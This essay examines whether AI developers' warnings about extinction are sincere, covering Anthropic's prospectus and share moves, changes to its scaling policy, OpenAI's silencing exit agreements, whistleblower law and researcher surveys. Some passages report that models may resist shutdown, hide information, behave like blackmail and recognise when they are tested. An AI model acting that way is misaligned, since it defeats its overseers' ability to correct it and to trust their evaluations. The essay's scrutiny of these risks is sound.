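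For the first, Alexander cites a large survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander says a few lines earlier. The mistake weakens his argument only a little, since Hinton left in order to speak and no longer had an employer whose products his warnings could promote. Alexander also lists people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

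These people make it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. They tell us less about why the companies talk about it. A company can advertise a true claim, and a professor who agrees with the claim hasn't shown that the company made it out of concern for the public.

Alexander's second reason rests on dated statements:

| Speaker | Before running an AI company | What he said or did |
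|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2013, not employed in technology | Discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others |
| Musk | 2014 | Called AI "our biggest existential threat" and leaned towards regulatory oversight |
| Altman | February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began | Called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it |
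| Amodei | July 2017, an employee at OpenAI | Worried in an interview about an arms race in which companies let safety slide |

Amodei's 2013 debate is the most persuasive example, because he had no AI product to promote and nobody could have known he ever would. Musk's example is weaker than Alexander suggests, because he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. But he later gave $10 million to AI safety research when he didn't yet own an AI company, so the donation is unlikely to have been advertising.

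Altman's statement is closer to the disputed period. He wrote that regulation would ideally hold back "the bad guys" and help "the good guys", and before the end of the year he helped found a company that presented itself as one of the good guys. He may not have been planning this in February, but his argument already included the favour for the right sort of developer that critics now suspect. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies". Some people say he was joking, while Alexander thinks it was the one time Altman was completely honest.

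So the early statements are good evidence that the worry came before the business, but they can't show that it has stayed independent of business interests. Someone who was sincere in 2013 may have since come to enjoy the benefits of being worried in public, and may now emphasise the fears that help his company over those that don't.

The third reason has some support in what Anthropic told its investors. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business. A company that expects strict regulation to hurt it would be foolish to frighten the public for profit. Companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, though, and a warning may help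 a company recruit good researchers years before it leads to hostile regulation.

Alexander is therefore right that the warnings are not a deliberate plot. But most of his evidence does not address Serazio's weaker claim, that they help to sell AI whatever the speaker intends.

### What Anthropic told its investors

When Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines in September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word it. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or engage in behaviour resembling blackmail. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks of all kinds, compared with 38 of more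 than 250 for SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company. Reuters noted that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

Anthropic's inclusion of catastrophe in its prospectus tells us little about how likely the company thinks it is. The State of AI argues that Anthropic had risked little by making such warnings until it made them under legal liability. This is only partly right, because a company faces more danger from leaving a risk out of its prospectus than from including it. Shareholders who lose money can complain that nobody warned them. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. After everything Amodei had published about catastrophe, the lawyers could hardly have left it out.

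More specific admissions deserve more weight. Anthropic said that its models may recognise when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also acknowledged that flaws could pass from one model into the next and be hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate them. These admissions don't make the product sound attractive to business customers, and researchers can investigate whether they are true.

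The filing's tone matters even more for the advertising explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

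A company uses its prospectus to persuade investors to buy its shares. If warnings of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic's prospectus should have been more dramatic than Amodei's essays, but Mowshowitz read it as less dramatic. The founders' letter to shareholders did make a sales pitch of a kind, but it presented the company as a remedy, created "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

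Amodei was firmer on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he wrote, for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and he said the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic had already sold shares worth $81.3 billion, so the promise could no longer increase the proceeds. A cynic might reply that it was also too late to put buyers off. Another possible explanation for the timing is that American rules restrict what a company may say in public while it is preparing to sell shares.

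### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing and announced the delay to the company's next model. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, based on the share count implied by its valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Such a gain makes it understandable that people suspect companies of profiting from their warnings.

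The shares had been volatile throughout. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, gives several of the prices below.

| Date | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Anthropic set its offer price |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | First day of trading; Amodei promised to pace AI development |
| 25 November | Low of $73.85 | The shares had fallen below the offer price the day before |
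| 27 November | Closed at $91.88 | Rise of about 11 per cent |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 | Amodei's essay and the announcement of the delay |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04 | Nasdaq said it would add Anthropic to its index of 100 large companies |

The general market explains little of the rise on 30 November, since the Nasdaq Composite gained only 1.45 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). But the index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to one of its benchmarks the next day, and funds that copy the benchmark would then have to buy the shares. An analyst had also estimated that Anthropic's revenue was heading for an annual rate of $89.1 billion. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed both of these as good news for the shares, and the training delay as bad news. A computer wrote that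 summary, so it isn't evidence of what traders were thinking, but the classification is sensible because delaying a model normally delays the revenue from it.

Index buying isn't a complete explanation either, because traders knew about it in advance and could already act on it on Friday. The remaining explanation is the rumour that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which Nolan says spread over the weekend. Anthropic hasn't confirmed it, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. If investors bought the shares because of the rumour, they were rewarding something dangerous, much as Serazio would expect. But they would have been paying for a valuable ability they had heard rumours about, and Amodei's warnings may have played no part.

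The first day of trading suggests how easy it is to read too much into these prices. Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, and the shares ended the day about 13 per cent below their opening price. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American share indexes had just hit a seven-month low, and new shares often swing widely. Yet someone who thought warnings were bad for business could cite the fall with as much justification as others cite the rise on 30 November.

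Testing whether investors reward warnings would require comparing many of them, separating those that came with product news from those that didn't, and adjusting for market-wide moves. Anthropic hasn't been public long enough for that. Insiders may still believe that warnings raise the share price, and some have reason to care about the price. As many as 303 million previously restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

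### A warning that happens to pay

A locksmith who warns his customers about burglars may have taken up the trade because burglars once robbed him. His warning is sincere, but it also helps him sell locks. A customer who knows this has no reason to call him a liar, but would do better to ask the police how common burglary is.

AI companies may have come to benefit from warning about AI without anyone planning it. Founders who sincerely feared AI attracted staff and donors who shared their fear, and some of their companies grew large. Their warnings are now both sincere and useful to them, and probably get more publicity than equally sincere opinions that would cost the company money. Readers can distinguish such a warning from one made for profit by looking at what the speaker says when the company has nothing to gain.

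Private meetings are one such occasion. In 2017, while Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave its executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. By Hedley's account, which Alexander quotes from *The New Yorker*, Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept returning to how to raise more money. This is one participant's memory of an old dispute, but if it is accurate, Amodei's side was raising the danger with no customers present, and a colleague who wanted to beat competitors saw no commercial use for it.

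If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic softened its language for investors in its prospectus, its extinction warnings were probably not meant to sell shares. But Anthropic would then be describing the same danger differently to different audiences, which is a reason to doubt its candour even if its warnings are sincere.

Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Emails showing that staff timed a warning to a share sale, or dropped one because it would alarm customers, would be strong evidence of insincerity. It would be strong evidence of sincerity if executives had written to each other that they worried about catastrophe and agreed that mentioning it would hurt the business. Hedley's presentation is the closest thing to such evidence in the public record, but he gave it four years before Anthropic existed.

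## What pushes companies and their staff to play danger down?

Page Hedley recalls that when he presented his plan for avoiding an AI arms race in 2017, he was asked how OpenAI could win. A general warning about AI may help a company, but a specific warning about its next model can delay a product, and the company pays the people best placed to give that warning. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If he is right, the public warnings understate what insiders believe.

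### Shares in the company

AI developers pay their researchers partly in shares, which the researchers earn by staying at the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that nobody at Anthropic receives any until they have worked there for six months. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $3 million, and holding back a risky model would lower the price by 10 per cent. She would lose $300,000, while the benefit of avoiding an accident would be spread over everyone it might have hurt. The loss isn't certain. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay, but she could hardly have counted on a rise.

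OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. The board had not accused him of endangering anyone, and many employees liked him or thought the board had explained itself badly. Still, OpenAI had given control to a non-profit board so that it could overrule commercial interests, and the board could not do so when employees with shares to sell opposed it.

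### How a stake changes a verdict

An employee who owns shares in the company can sincerely underestimate a danger. People tend to judge evidence less critically when it supports a conclusion they want to reach, often without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, using a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of students read the same case papers, then one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They bargained over a settlement for small sums of real money. If they failed to agree, the award set by a judge who had read the same papers applied. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for coming close, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

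Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the papers and half learned them afterwards. In the first group, students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $18,555 higher on average than those playing the driver. In the second group, the gap was $6,936. In the first group, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second. Both groups had the same papers and incentives, so most of the first group's gap must have come from reading the evidence with a side already in mind.

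AI researchers are like the first group, because they join a company before they read the test results. The comparison is limited because the students had only a few dollars at stake and no expertise, and it is hard to say whether a researcher's training would outweigh a much larger stake. The bias can also run the other way, since someone hired to find dangers has reasons to find them. Studies of industry sponsorship in other fields are a closer comparison. But the experiment shows why asking a developer to be honest isn't enough. In a follow-up, three of the researchers found that telling participants about the bias did little to reduce it, but making them list the weaknesses in their own case nearly eliminated failed negotiations.

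### The race, and a promise to pause

Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself about his life's work with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Companies reason the same way about their rivals, and this has changed what they promise.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework that sorted models into AI safety levels and required stricter safeguards at each level. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised to stop if its safeguards could not keep up, and a later statement, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. An outside analysis, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes the promise as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. In a footnote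 to the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do so.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The table compares the wording of the original, the last version before the change (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)) and the new one (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)).

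| Version | Anthropic's words | When it would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in training matched one that needed the third level of security, and that security was not ready |
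| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry | When it has a highly capable model and lacks strong safeguards, but only if it is clearly ahead or all competitors at that level have strong safeguards |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could, for example, fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic is ahead with such a model, it must delay until it can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

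Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic did drop its unconditional pledge, but a conditional one remains. The dropped pledge had also been weaker than it looked. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic had said it might lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have had to admit how great the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

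The remaining conditions will rarely apply. Amodei says that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will not often have "clear evidence" that nobody else is close. The alternative condition requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor at that level, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). By July it had added to the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It postponed a training run in November, but the policy had not required it to.

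### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the public cares about the total risk from AI, which depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

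In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from intelligence agencies.

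These are serious reasons, and Anthropic deserves some credit for stating them openly. It pointed out that it could have kept the promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always pass. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while reckless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen", and that it had met the third level on its own without an unreasonable burden. So it withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep. The new version no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

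Two earlier changes had also made the policy easier to follow shortly before Anthropic had to follow it. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for the fourth level before training any model that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it began applying the third level. In May it also narrowed the third level's security standard, which would no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that capabilities don't come in neat levels, and that so few employees could steal a model that leaving them out of the standard hardly affected the risk. Both arguments may be right, but the timing is also what we would expect if an approaching deadline made them more persuasive.

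Anthropic's new policy may have made it easier to be candid about danger, though the company may also do less to avoid it. Under the original promise, a team that found a model too dangerous for its safeguards would have stopped the company's work, which gave everyone a reason to hope for a reassuring result. Such a finding is now less disruptive. Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to its rivals.

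Other developers have made similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can now cite the others' behaviour as a reason to relax its requirements. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees asked the government to help solve this problem.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

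OpenAI used its former employees' shares to keep them quiet. In May 2024 Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement when he left in April 2024. The *New York Times* put his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up most of his family's wealth. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he wanted to be free to say so. His case is known because he refused. Outsiders couldn't tell who had signed, so they couldn't know whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints.

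The day after Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The signatures make his ignorance harder to excuse, but they don't prove that he lied, because a busy executive may sign papers without reading them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, though it had not tied them to shares, and said it would stop.

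On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that companies know much more than the public about the risks of their models and have little obligation to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to make four commitments:

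1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't take away vested shares or other benefits in retaliation.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
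4. Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. The signatories conceded that companies have legitimate secrets, and wanted this demand to apply only as a last resort.

Anthropic has since adopted much of the first demand. Its scaling policy rules out agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer or another executive, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But it does not promise to protect people who publish confidential information, and reports go to its own executives and board. An employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak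 would not count as a breach.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can take a large risk without breaking the law, as *A Right to Warn* points out.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

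The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They are protected if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or over the problem, but not if they post on social media or call a journalist. It probably would not have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining and made his complaint on X. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about where the race was leading, which is difficult to report as a specific danger.

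Other laws give whistleblowers partial protection. Since its stock market listing, Anthropic has been subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This could help someone who believed that the company had misled investors about a model's safety. OpenAI's staff don't have the same protection while the company stays private, though federal rules forbid any company to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can cover those who go public when there is an imminent danger. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States who report a substantial danger to public safety, and would stop companies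 from making them waive that protection.

None of these laws would secure a researcher another job. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and if a researcher sues one, the others may be reluctant to hire them.

### Loyalty

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He says that OpenAI formally warned him for this, and that before it dismissed him in April 2024, a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

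OpenAI said that it had dismissed him for leaking information, not for raising security concerns. He replied that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal. Outsiders can't settle this, since both sides have reasons to favor their own account. But if the question about loyalty was asked, colleagues who heard about it would have learned that taking a concern to the board could count against them.

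Loyalty can also discourage criticism, even when nobody threatens critics. Many people join Anthropic because they think powerful AI is coming anyway and that a careful company should be among those building it. To them, anything that slows Anthropic down can seem to help a less careful company. Coxon wrote that his colleagues there understood the stakes but felt they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He told Mills that there was sometimes perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. An employee who thinks this way might fear AI and still dismiss a warning about the company's next model.

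### When the worried people leave

People who think their employer is being reckless are more likely to resign. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 20 put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and 80 put it at 5 per cent. The average estimate is 14 per cent. If 15 of the worried researchers resign, the average among those who remain falls to just under 8 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and the models are as dangerous as before. The remaining staff may then become less worried because they hear fewer objections at work.

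OpenAI has repeatedly lost staff who were worried about safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, Amodei led a safety-focused faction that usually lost arguments to a more commercial one, and he left with his allies to found Anthropic in 2021. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that by his estimate the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI, and about 16 were left. OpenAI could hire replacements, but they would have less standing to object.

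Many people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, which probably made Anthropic's staff more worried on average. Coxon's comparison fits this, since he said many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. But people who think nobody should build superintelligence are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and those who come to think so may leave, as Coxon did. A survey of either company's employees would therefore not show what a typical expert thinks after seeing the evidence.

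### Hinton and Leike

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect Google, which he said had acted "very responsibly". His testimony is useful because it shows that a scientist of his standing felt unable to speak freely while working at a company he had no quarrel with.

He gave up a senior position, but a younger researcher would have given up more. He was 75, and said at the time that he was also getting too old for detailed technical work. Prospect notes that very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that present-day AI is conscious. That is a reason to be cautious about his views on minds, but it doesn't explain why he would invent a danger when leaving a job he liked.

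When Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received what it was promised. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI broke up the team.

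Leike gave up his leadership of one of the best-known groups in his field, but within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. A sceptic could discount his opinion of OpenAI's culture for that reason. His complaint about computing power is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount and could have published figures to show that it had kept its promise.

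### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that his fellow AI builders "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity this decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), though its headline wrongly places all three years at Anthropic.

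He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. That vesting date was shortly before the company's listing. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he does have a financial interest, but he has also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

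Prospect called him a "junior researcher" and complained that the press had shown little interest in where his claims came from. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that journalists treat people in the industry as experts and put the industry's critics in a "sceptics box". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, was much ruder. He wrote that people without the "experience, wisdom, or credentials" were making an unsubstantiated claim, and asked why they had discovered their employers' faults only after years of high pay.

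Coxon's age and his four months at Anthropic are good reasons not to rely on his forecast, but they matter less when he reports what his colleagues say. He told WIRED that people at Anthropic used phrases such as "crunch time" to describe the next year or two. Four months is long enough to hear that, though perhaps not to know how many people think so. Bode also writes that Coxon expects software to gain "full human-level awareness", which Coxon doesn't appear to have claimed. The dangers Coxon described were hacking and systems acquiring power and resources, neither of which requires a conscious machine.

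Evan Hubinger's reply makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as an inexperienced outlier. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here" about what people at the company believe, and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. He agreed that current models are not an extinction threat and said that Anthropic was "trying its best". But he also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

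Bode dismisses the 10 per cent figure as an off-the-cuff calculation, and Hubinger didn't explain in his reply how he reached it. But Hubinger's statement about the missing plan concerns work he leads. It was also awkward for his employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He made it while still working there, so the pressure to play danger down doesn't silence everyone. Fortune found that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon, but nobody outside the company can tell how many others agreed and kept quiet.

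## Do the people who build AI know more about its risks than others do?

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, estimates that AI has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. His work there informs only part of that estimate. The rest depends on things like viruses, computer networks and governments, and people don't learn much about those by building language models.

### What builders see first

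Staff at a frontier developer can use a model before outsiders can. They can also read its training records, study its failed versions and sometimes use it without the filters that customers get. Outsiders heard about the July attack on Hugging Face because it hit another company, but if an agent nearly escaped from a test, only the developer would know.

This advantage is large in judging how fast AI is improving. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic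 co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could have helped competitors. Anthropic's staff can therefore check this claim, which everyone else has to take largely on trust.

Developers don't always understand the data they have. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Because people still understand little of what goes on inside the models, a developer may know exactly what a model did but have little idea why.

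Some people with inside access have become much more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November he thought there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people or overthrew the government. He was speaking for himself, and Mother Jones notes that most people who fear an AI takeover expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. He may have seen something they haven't, but unless he can describe it, outsiders can't tell whether his alarm comes from new evidence or from views he already held.

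### What building a model does not teach

Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is partly about models, which he knows well, and partly about the internet. The Guardian put this and five other claims about AI to specialists, whose answers Moskovsky Komsomolets summarised. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey's cybersecurity centre, said that the internet is so varied that it is hard to design a network of hijacked computers that survives everywhere. He added that traffic tends to route around damage. Gary Marcus doubted that anyone could disable Cloudflare, Google or Amazon's cloud business for long without a state's help. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, blamed the July break-in on poor human supervision and an amount of computing power that only OpenAI had.

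Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the arguments that AI could cause human extinction "don't really hold water" and help AI companies recruit, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so at least one of the company's advisers rejects its leaders' worst fears.

These specialists know more than Amodei about the defences but probably less about the next model. Marcus relied partly on a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos could break into only small, weakly defended systems on its own. This is a good reason to doubt that existing models could bring down the internet. But Amodei was talking about a stronger swarm that didn't exist yet, and the limits of Mythos are a poor guide to what that swarm could do.

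Biology raises a similar problem. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and he thinks the attempt would probably fail, since "otherwise, drug design would be very easy" (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). His objection applies no matter who does the laboratory work.

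But not all biologists are reassuring. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, warns that AI tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise needed for dangerous work, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. She and Xing can both be right, because it is much easier to start a terrible epidemic than to kill everyone. Anyone estimating the risk of extinction has to account for that difference, and machine-learning researchers have no special way of measuring it.

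The chance of a nuclear war depends even less on machine learning. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control the weapons have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if militaries brought AI into the decision to launch. Few AI engineers have experience of how armed forces work.

### What 1,580 researchers said

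AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

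Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent, pulled up by some very large estimates. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

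These estimates cover both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but lose all control over their future. The general version of the question also has no deadline, whereas Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, so the survey doesn't show that half of AI researchers agree with him.

The survey team varied the wording to see how much it mattered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 round between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 per cent for the general question but 10 per cent for a version about people being unable to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two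 versions, and the second wording probably raised the estimates by suggesting how a disaster might happen. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the 2023 answers as similar across versions, which is fair if the claim is only that many researchers see a substantial risk, but less fair if the aim is to choose between 5 and 10 per cent.

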